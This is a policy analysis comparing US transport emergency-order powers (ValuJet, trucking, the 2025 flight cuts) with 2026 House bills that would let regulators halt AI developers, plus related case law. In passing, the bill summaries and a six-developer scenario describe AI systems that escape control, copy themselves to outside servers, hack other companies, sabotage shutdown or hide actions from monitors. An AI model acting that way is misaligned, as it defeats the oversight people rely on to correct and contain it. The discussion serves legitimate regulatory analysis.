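The FAA can avoid such a fight by persuading the airline to stop voluntarily. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA stepped up a review of the airline that it had begun in February and found what it called "serious deficiencies". FAA Administrator David Hinson said the agency had asked ValuJet to stop operating and the airline had agreed (The Virginian-Pilot, *ValuJet Grounds All Planes*, 1996).

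The agreement was a consent order that set out what ValuJet had to do before it could fly again. The airline had to revise its manuals and develop new maintenance training, Lopez reported on the aviation news site FlightGlobal. It also had to pay $2 million toward the FAA's review, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Consent Decree With ValuJet Requires Three-Part Program*. The shutdown was severe even though ValuJet had consented to it. The airline parked 51 aircraft and stood down 4,000 workers.

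The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate on August 29 but let the airline, which had served 31 cities, restart only gradually. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights*, it could fly at most nine aircraft to four cities at first, and 15 aircraft to 18 cities within four weeks. A regulator could also lift a halt on one AI developer in stages, allowing small training runs before large ones.

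Four days after returning ValuJet's certificate, the FAA (1996) issued an emergency order suspending Rich International Airlines, largely because of discrepancies in its crew training records. The agency could evidently still act without an airline's consent.

The ValuJet case also raised doubts about the FAA's motives. At a U.S. House hearing, one member said that Hinson was still calling the airline safe on June 11, six days before the shutdown. Many of the problems listed in the consent order were months old, and the member suspected that politics had played a part. The FAA could answer that its review had only just shown how serious the problems were. But an agency that targets a single company has to explain both what the company did wrong and why the agency acted when it did.

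### Trucking companies

A fourth agency in the Department of Transportation, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), can shut down a trucking company. Under section 521(b)(5) of title 49, it must act when it finds that violations of the safety rules pose an imminent hazard. It can order a vehicle or driver off the road, or order an employer to stop all or part of its operations, but the order cannot be more restrictive than necessary. The company can get a review within 10 days of the order.

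Congress wrote this power for one carrier at a time. The FMCSA has to find violations, so it could not easily use the power against a dangerous practice that was legal and common in the industry. "Imminent hazard" also means something different here than in pipeline law. It is a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death unless it is stopped immediately. The definition does not depend on how long a formal proceeding would take.

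In 2024 the agency closed Monique Trucking, a California company with a history of violations, after one of its drivers was involved in a fatal crash in Colorado, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA orders California trucking company to shut down after deadly crash*.

An order against one company is easy to evade if the owner can start another. FreightWaves' *FMCSA shuts down 2 related Texas carriers* describes a Houston business that reportedly reappeared under a new name after the FMCSA had put it out of business. The agency had to show that the two companies were related and then shut down both. An order halting one AI developer would also need to cover affiliates and successors, since a developer can copy a partly trained model to another company's data center much faster than a trucking company can buy new trucks.

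### The flight cuts of November 2025

The FAA based its order of November 7, 2025, on evidence about the air traffic control system. In voluntary safety reports from October, people who used the system expressed concern about its performance. The FAA also saw signs of stress in its safety data, particularly at the 40 airports where it cut flights. In its *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), it added that this stress was correlated with staffing. Neither the order nor the cancellation contains figures that would let an outsider check the finding.

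Since no airline was at fault, none could escape the order by proving that it was safe, though the FAA said it would consider changes for good cause. A regulator might likewise restrict all AI developers if, for example, there were too few independent evaluators to test new models properly. It would need evidence of how many models the evaluators could test, but it would not have to accuse any developer of wrongdoing.

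The FAA relied on its emergency power and on section 40103, which lets it assign the use of the nation's airspace and change those assignments in the public interest. Airlines were losing some of their access to a system the government runs. AI developers mostly train models in private data centers, so a regulator would probably need a new statute to ration their computing similarly.

A capacity limit can also apply to a single airport. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) reduced scheduled flights at the overloaded airport that June, after proceedings on how to reduce delays. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA launches investigation into US airlines over flight cuts* (2025), the FAA called it unprecedented to make all commercial airlines cut domestic flights.

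The cuts applied to scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. They were supposed to rise in four steps, but the last two never took effect.

| From 6 a.m. on | Cut first planned | Cut actually required |
|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 4% | 4% |
| November 11 | 6% | 6% |
| November 13 | 8% | 6% |
| November 14 | 10% | 6% |
| November 15 | 10% | 3% |
| November 17 | 10% | None |

### Sharing the cuts among competitors

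Each airline had to cut the same percentage of its flights at each of the 40 airports. This preserved the airlines' relative positions and saved the FAA from deciding whose flights mattered most. But large airlines sell many flights that smaller regional companies operate for them, so the agency had to decide which company's flights to count.

The order counted flights under the airline that sold them, and capped the reduction for any one operating company at 15 percent. Suppose an airline sells 100 daily flights at an airport, of which it operates 60 and a regional partner operates 40. A 10 percent cut means 10 flights. Without the cap, the airline could take all 10 from its partner, which would lose a quarter of its flights. The cap limits the partner's loss to six, so the airline has to cancel at least four of its own. The cap also benefits towns that depend on regional flights.

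The FAA also had to make sure that no airline lost its airport slots by complying. Some busy airports require a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a certain time, and an airline can lose a slot it does not use. The order treated slots as used if an airline gave up the flights to comply.

Spreading the cuts evenly over the day was harder, because airlines would have to coordinate. If they all canceled evening flights, controllers' morning workload would not fall. Competitors that agree to reduce their output risk breaking antitrust law, so the FAA consulted the Department of Justice, which said it was "not presently inclined" to act against steps taken to comply. Antitrust lawyers were to attend any discussions between airlines, and the airlines could not discuss prices.

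The burden of an AI halt would be harder to divide. A developer that had just finished training a model could sell it during the halt, while a competitor halfway through a similar run would have nothing new to sell and would lose far more. A percentage cut in computing would not completely solve this problem.

### Changing and enforcing the order

The FAA eased the cuts as controllers returned to work. Staffing triggers, which occur when a facility has too few controllers for its normal traffic, had peaked at 81 on November 8, according to RTTNews' *FAA to lift flight reduction emergency order on November 17*. *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), which the agency issued on the day the shutdown ended, held the cuts at 6 percent. It also let airlines count voluntary cuts to international flights, and barred most private and charter flights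 from 12 of the airports, except medical flights and aircraft based there.

The new order also let the FAA change the percentage by posting a notice on its website. Two days later, the agency's *Addendum to November 12, 2025, Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order* (2025) lowered the cuts to 3 percent. This flexibility suited the hazard because the agency could measure it every day.

Enforcement was much weaker than the text of the order suggested. A large airline faced a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit, and a small one up to $16,630. By November 14 the FAA had found that some airlines had not cut enough flights. Its *Letter of Investigation* (2025), dated December 1, asked airlines for evidence of compliance within 30 days. Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* (2026) reported that the agency closed the investigation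 in May 2026 without seeking fines. The FAA found that every airline but one had substantially complied, and it gave that one a warning.

That is hard to reconcile with figures from the analytics firm Cirium, which Reuters also cites. On the last full day of the order, airlines canceled 0.25 percent of flights at the 40 airports rather than the required 3 percent. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights would have canceled two or three instead of 30, and could have owed about $2 million for that day. The FAA may have seen little point in punishing airlines after the danger had passed. But airlines now have less reason to take the next order seriously, and those that made the full cuts lost business to those that did not.

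An airline could have asked a federal court of appeals to review the order, but it would have gained little by suing over cuts that lasted only ten days.

### Stopping every flight

In a rare total halt on September 11, 2001, the FAA ordered all civilian aircraft to land at the nearest airport after hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. About 4,500 aircraft landed, and airlines began flying again two days later. The legal basis was probably the same as in 2025, the FAA's control of the airspace and its emergency power. The agency acted through air traffic controllers, whose instructions pilots generally have to follow.

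The FAA had little evidence that any particular remaining flight was dangerous. But it could not tell which aircraft hijackers might still control, and a short halt would do little harm compared with another attack. Later that month, Congress spread the cost of the halt beyond the airlines by providing $5 billion to compensate them for losses from the halt and the attacks, whereas the 2025 order offered airlines no compensation.

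The FAA has since stopped departures nationwide twice because of problems with its own technology, in January 2023 and on November 13, 2026. The second stop began after new equipment overloaded older parts of the air traffic control system, and it lasted more than four hours, according to the Associated Press' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026). More than 3,000 flights already in the air landed safely. Airlines canceled over 2,500 flights the next day because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

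## The AI emergency-order bills of 2026

Congress has not given any agency a power over AI training comparable to the FAA's power to stop every flight. On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government halt some of an AI developer's work before a hearing. Both bills use a threshold to decide which companies the government can order to stop, but each order applies to one developer. Neither bill authorizes an industry-wide order.

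The broader bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. They developed it as part of a larger framework called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 contains the emergency power.

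The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is much shorter and deals mainly with shutting down AI systems already in use. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it after an OpenAI system hacked another company, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

### Which developers section 8 covers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. To fall into any of them, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The higher tiers also depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

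| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish reports on new models, report safety incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, have it audited every year, register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety continuously |

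Section 8 uses the lowest tier, so the Secretary of Commerce could halt a new company that had no revenue. This makes sense, because a developer's lack of money doesn't make its model safer. But the government would know much less about such a company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, only very large developers have to hire an outside organization, which must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. With a small developer, the Secretary might learn of a danger only from an incident report.

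The total of 10^26 operations includes the training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must review the threshold every two years and can raise it but not lower it. The review must consider advances in algorithms, which is odd because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If a better algorithm let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, that model could fall below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

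The definitions also leave some doubt about whether they cover training still under way. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and it must be available or in use in commerce. A developer whose run was 30 percent complete might argue that it did not yet have a frontier model. The Secretary could answer that section 8 expressly covers development, and that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a run. The Secretary's reading is probably the better one, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by counting planned computation toward the threshold.

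### The finding of imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

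- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

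The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is looser than the pipeline definition of an imminent hazard, which requires a substantial likelihood of harm that may occur before a formal proceeding could end. In the Act, "present" describes the risk, not the harm. If a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, but they would need two years to do it, the risk arguably exists today. On that reading, "imminent" adds very little. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so a small chance of a very large disaster might qualify.

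The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Department of Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must first apply them to the developer. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary does not have to consider an order's effect on the economy or on customers, as PHMSA must when it issues an industry-wide pipeline order. This could be a serious omission if thousands of businesses relied on the model. Section 8 also does not require that an order be limited at the outset to what is necessary, but it has nearly the same effect, because the Secretary must withdraw any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

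### What an order contains

Each order must identify "the frontier developer subject to the order" and the model or models it covers. It must describe what the developer is doing that creates the risk, what the developer has to stop and by when, and what would end the order. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must explain how, but the Secretary can issue an order even if nobody knows of a fix.

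An order could restrict only some of a developer's activities. For example, it could forbid the developer to give outside customers access to a model but let its own safety researchers keep using it. An order could also require specified safeguards, for example by prohibiting further training until the developer had secured the model's parameters against theft. The MD-11 directive set a similar condition.

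The sponsors anticipated the kind of evasion the FMCSA has seen from trucking companies that reopen under new names. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors. It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them to do what it forbids. The definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so a directly owned subsidiary might not count. The order would probably still bind a subsidiary that knowingly continued its parent's training run, because the two would be acting together. The AI Kill Switch Act's simpler definition covers both direct and indirect control.

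### Modified and derived models

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to any version of the model made by modifying its parameters, including by fine-tuning it, removing parts of it or merging it with another model. Without this clause, a developer could train the model for a few more hours and claim that it was no longer the one covered by the order.

The order also applies to models that a developer derives from the original after the order arrives, if their training relies in substantial part on the original's outputs, parameters or internal workings. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. A distilled model can have entirely different parameters and still reproduce much of what made the original dangerous. It may also take far less computation to train, so this clause could cover a model that used fewer than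 10^26 operations.

The clause makes an order more like an airworthiness directive, except that the order binds only the developer and those connected to it, not everyone who has the model. Suppose a developer has published a model's parameters, and an unrelated company downloads them and fine-tunes the model. The new version is the kind of model the order covers, but the order doesn't bind the company, which may not have trained anything above the threshold itself. The Secretary would need a separate order to stop the company, and might not have the power to issue one.

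If a competitor had distilled the model even a week before the order, its copy would not be a derived model under the clause. The Secretary could still name that copy in an order to the competitor, but only if it was itself a frontier model.

### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary must first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets advance notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can explain why in writing and act at once. In the bill, "emergency order" means any order under section 8, but only a provisional order issued without advance notice is an emergency order in the sense that applies to the transport orders.

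The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. An officer chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing, so it is less independent than the NTSB's review of an airline's suspension. But the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.

A provisional order ends after 45 days, seven days after the Secretary decides on a hearing request, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40, leaving only five days to issue a final order before the provisional order expires. If the Secretary missed the 30-day deadline, he or she could not issue a final order until making the decision, and the provisional order would still expire on day 45.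 This is a stronger limit than the one on railroad orders.

The Secretary cannot avoid the limit by issuing another provisional order on the same facts. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days, longer than the 96 days that a run of 10^26 operations would take on 30,000 chips.

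A developer could also ask for an order to be ended early, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. After that, the developer would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. An individual who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

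### Halting six developers

Suppose six companies, A to F, have each begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. A's model copies itself to outside servers, and investigators suspect that a new training method caused this. The Secretary wants all six companies to stop. The evidence would differ for each company.

| Developer | Situation | Could the Secretary make the finding? |
|---|---|---|
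| A | Its model escaped | Yes |
| B | Is training a similar model with the same method | Probably, by comparison with A |
| C | Used the same method, has finished training and now sells the model | Perhaps for sales and internal use, but there is no training run left to stop |
| D | Uses the same method, but its run is only a tenth complete | Doubtful, unless the Secretary can show that continuing is dangerous |
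| E | Is training a larger model with a different method | Doubtful |
| F | Will not disclose its method | Not without more information |

The Secretary would need six orders, each with its own finding about that developer's model. Showing that the six were dangerous as a group would not be enough. If each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent. But each finding has to concern a particular developer's work on "that model", so the Secretary could rely only on the 5 percent risk in each case. Section 8 seems to leave no room to add risks together across companies, although the pipeline law leaves some room to do so.

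The first six orders might still be fairly easy to issue. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could reuse much of the text and issue all six on the same day. Together, they could halt the whole frontier of the industry for up to 45 days on limited evidence, as long as each order had some basis.

Keeping the halt in place would be much harder. If all six developers asked for hearings on day 10, the department would have to finish six hearings by day 40 and six written findings by day 45. To keep all six stopped for a year, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order, a final order and three renewals for each developer, or 30 in total, 24 of which would require a full finding. The halt would probably shrink as the Secretary failed to justify it for developers like E and F.

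A seventh company could also begin training while the other six were stopped. An industry-wide order would bind it automatically, but under section 8 the Secretary would have to learn of the run before ordering it to stop. That might take time, since only large developers have to register with the government and the Secretary cannot subpoena information under section 8.

### Could one order cover all six?

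The Secretary might try to save work by listing all six developers in one document, but Section 8 refers to a single developer throughout. In federal statutes, singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. The context here suggests one developer per order, because the sponsors wrote "model or models" but not "developer or developers". Still, a court might see little harm in a joint document if it contained six separate findings.

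A single order covering several developers would save little beyond paperwork, and it would create a new problem. Each developer in a hearing is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on in issuing the order. If one order covered six competitors, each could ask for the evidence about the other five, which might include their trade secrets and security weaknesses.

Section 8 does not allow an industry-wide order without a separate finding about each developer's model, and the exclusivity clause rules out most other legal grounds for one. The clause makes section 8 the only way for any federal agency or official, including the President, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorize such a limit only if it expressly refers to section 8. A developer could sue to block an order that broke this rule.

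The clause would also rule out the method the FAA used for the MD-11. The Commerce Department could not cite imminent catastrophic risk as good cause to skip notice and comment and issue an emergency rule halting all training above 10^26 operations. It also could not avoid the clause by ordering data centers to cut off the developers' computing, because the clause covers any action that has the effect of limiting their work.

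The clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason. An official could cite another reason, such as an electricity shortage, espionage or a danger that is real but not yet imminent, and the developers would then argue that it was a pretext. The clause also binds only the federal government. Elsewhere the bill stops states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but it does not mention state emergency halts. A state might therefore have more freedom than the President to stop all developers within its borders.

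The exclusivity clause is a strange choice for a bill about emergencies. It reasonably protects developers from improvised orders, since a President could otherwise stretch an old statute to punish a company for political reasons. But if a hazard affected the whole industry, the government would have only a power designed for one developer at a time, because the clause would have ruled out its other options. Congress would have to pass another law to allow a wider halt. The pipeline law had the same gap until 2016, although PHMSA could at least issue an emergency rule.

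### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a different emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident would have to involve an AI system doing at least one of the following outside structured testing:

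- sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend;
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This trigger is narrower than the one in the FRONTIER Act in that it requires an incident. If laboratory tests showed that a model could help design a pathogen, the Secretary of Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait until an incident occurred. The trigger is also wider in that the incident does not have to hurt anyone, so it would cover a model hiding a single harmless action from its monitor.

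The exception for testing may be too broad. In making the case for separate legislation in November, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said AI models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A developer could argue that such an incident began as a test and was therefore exempt. The better answer is that the test ends once the system reaches another company's computers, but the bill should make that explicit.

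The bill covers only companies that meet two thresholds. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer such technology to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company could therefore train a very large model and remain outside the law because it had not yet sold anything. The bill also exempts companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

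The computing threshold can be compared with the FRONTIER Act's. The run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips would use about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $208 million at $3 per chip-hour. At that price, $100 million would buy about 5 × 10^25 operations, and at $1.50 it would buy almost 10^26. The threshold, measured in operations, therefore rises as computing gets cheaper. But the Secretary has to update both definitions every year and can widen or narrow them, which is more flexible than a threshold that can only go up.

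Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order "the covered entity at issue" to take action in proportion to it. Other developers are not at issue, even if they use the same methods. One incident could still lead to orders against two companies, for example if one had built the model and the other was running it for customers. The Secretary could not halt all six developers in the earlier example until each had had its own incident.

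The bill lists actions that an order may include: stopping the system from answering requests, ending or suspending users' access, and shutting the system down. It does not list stopping a training run. The list is not exhaustive, and another part of the bill mentions reducing the computing a system receives, so the Secretary might try to halt training as a proportionate response. But the bill calls its scheme a "deployment-corrections framework", which suggests the sponsor was thinking of models already in use.

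The Kill Switch Act is stricter in other ways. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and it would require the Secretary to verify that a company had obeyed an order. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million per day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify when it should end.

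The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The NTSB's review of an FAA emergency determination has the same deadlines, but here the Secretary would be reviewing his or her own order, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

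The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. A Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk might be unenforceable under the exclusivity clause. The sponsors could fix this by citing section 8 in the Kill Switch Act.

### Later proposals

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributed these terms to a Reuters report and noted that the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.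 Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that they might introduce the bill as early as mid-September.

A power to block a model's release is narrower than a power to halt its developer. The company could still train the model and use it internally, so blocking release would do little about the risk that the model escapes beforehand.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a block would not normally count as an emergency order, because a judge would decide before the company had to stop. Courts were usually too slow when the Department of Transportation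 needed them to stop dangerous shipments. A months-long training run would give a judge more time, but a model that is already spreading to other computers may not. The bill targeted particular models, not a class of developers.

On November 19, Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs said it would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. "Targeted" suggests orders against particular models, and so probably against one developer at a time, but it is unclear from the sponsors' announcement whether one order could cover several developers with the same problem. Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could add a power like the one PHMSA received in 2016.

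Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to proposing limits for a whole class of developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

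The waiting period would apply to every leading developer, but Congress would adopt it in advance as a permanent rule, not as an emergency order. It would slow these companies without requiring the government to find that any of them was dangerous. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so the essay offers little support for an industry-wide halt, though it does support blocking a particular developer's training run.

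Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but called Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. The SAFE AI Act would also let states go further than federal law. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states more, but apparently would not limit their power to order a halt.

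None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan proposed revisions to it on November 19, so section 8 could still change. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

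| Proposal | Halt of one developer | Halt of a class | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, including training | No | In House committee, with revisions proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, but training is doubtful | No | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft | Only the release of a model | None reported | Under negotiation in September, without a public text |
| Anthropic's bill | Only a particular model, through a court | None reported | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
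| SAFE AI Act | Probably | Not settled | Outline published, text to follow |
| Amodei's principles | Yes, for risky training | No, but a waiting period for all leading developers | Proposed in an essay |

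## How courts treat an emergency order that binds a whole industry

If the government used an emergency order to stop all training above 10^26 operations, the developers' lawyers would probably start by arguing that the order was actually a rule issued without notice and comment. It would look like a rule because it would bind a whole class of companies and govern their future conduct.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lost a case in 2025 because it had not sought public comment before imposing new duties on the country's largest airports. It had required them to screen workers entering secure areas and to buy equipment that detects explosives. TSA gave only the airports 60 days to comment, relying on a regulation that lets it change an airport's security program after hearing from that airport. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Judge Srinivasan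 (2025) wrote for the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit that imposing new duties on all of these airports was a rule, whatever TSA could do at a particular airport. The requirement also affected workers, who had to undergo the searches and might have had useful comments.

Congress can exempt an agency's emergency orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, as it did for the FAA. Other agencies usually need good cause to skip public comment. AI developers could also object under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a company's property without due process of law, which often means a hearing.

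### When each company has a right to be heard

The Supreme Court set out the basic distinction in two cases about property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street. They could send in written complaints, but the city decided what each of them owed without a hearing. The Court held that they had a right to argue their case and, if necessary, to present evidence.

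The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and a landowner complained that it had no chance to object. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that when a rule applies to "more than a few people", they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and that their protection is their power over the officials who make the rules. He accepted that general laws can hurt people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without giving them a hearing. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved fairly few people, each affected "upon individual grounds".

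In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Court applied this distinction to a whole industry. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroads, wanted to end a shortage of freight cars, so it made railroads pay extra for using each other's cars to encourage them to buy more of their own. Two railroads demanded an oral hearing, but the Court held that written submissions were enough. The commission had used facts about the industry to set a general policy and had not singled out any railroad based on its own circumstances.

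### Where five to ten developers fall

A class of five to ten AI developers is hard to classify because the two parts of Holmes's test lead to different results. The number is small, and a regulator could easily hear from every company. But the reason for a halt might be entirely general. If the government found that nobody could reliably test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the finding would be the same for every developer. The only individual fact would be how much computation each one was using.

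The reason for the order should probably matter more than the number of companies it binds. The decision in *Florida East Coast* depended on whether the agency was making a policy or resolving disputed facts about particular companies, and a policy can affect very few companies.

The government could still lose this advantage, depending on how it wrote the order. A threshold that also covered future developers would look like a policy, but an order that listed six companies and described each one's poor security would look like six separate decisions, and each company would have a strong claim to a hearing. Developers would also have a strong claim to a hearing if the order let them resume training by proving that their own models were safe, because the government would then have to judge each developer's evidence.

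A wider order therefore weakens a company's constitutional claim to a hearing but strengthens its claim that the public should have had a chance to comment. The pipeline law's formal hearings go beyond what the Constitution requires.

With so few companies, the government might also be able to skip publishing a proposed rule. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require publication if the agency names everyone subject to the rule and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice. Judge Brown (2012) explained in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that vague discussions do not count as notice, because companies need to know roughly what the agency is proposing, as they would from a published notice. A regulator could send a draft halt order to eight developers in an afternoon, and the act sets no minimum time for comments. But a ninth developer that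 the regulator did not know about would have had no notice, and the draft would give the other eight a few days to copy their models to data centers abroad.

### What counts as good cause

A halt without warning would have to qualify for the good cause exception. Courts say they read this exception narrowly, but they have been fairly generous to aviation regulators.

In September 1994 the FAA issued an emergency rule for all air tours in Hawaii. It generally barred tour aircraft from flying below 1,500 feet and required flotation gear on helicopters or life vests for everyone on board. The FAA counted 20 accidents and 24 deaths since 1991, with seven of the accidents in the first nine months of 1994. Seven accidents in nine months is about nine a year, roughly double the earlier rate. The FAA also explained why voluntary measures and existing rules were not enough. Judge Schroeder (1995),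 in *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*, upheld the rule for the Ninth Circuit. Schroeder contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the FAA banned parachuting without explaining the urgency, when the only known accident had happened two years before.

The operators also claimed a constitutional right to comment in advance, but the court held that complying with the Administrative Procedure Act was enough. The FAA had invited comments afterwards and suggested it might change the rule. But nine years later, the FAA's *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* (2003) made the emergency rule permanent by removing its expiry date.

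The D.C. Circuit accepted much less specific evidence in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Rogers, 2004). After the September 11 attacks, the FAA tried to revoke the certificates of two Saudi pilots whom TSA considered a security risk. On January 17, 2003, an administrative law judge ordered the agencies to let the pilots' lawyers question key witnesses by mid-February. A week later, the agencies dropped the case and issued new regulations without taking public comment. The regulations required the FAA to suspend a pilot's certificate automatically whenever TSA called the pilot a security threat.

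The pilots pointed out that the FAA could already revoke a dangerous pilot's certificate immediately, but the court found good cause because waiting for comments might have delayed action against a "possible imminent hazard". The ruling was generous, because the agencies acted 16 months after the attacks and their timing suggests that they also wanted to avoid the hearing. Courts may be similarly lenient if the government relies on classified evidence to argue that an AI model threatens national security.

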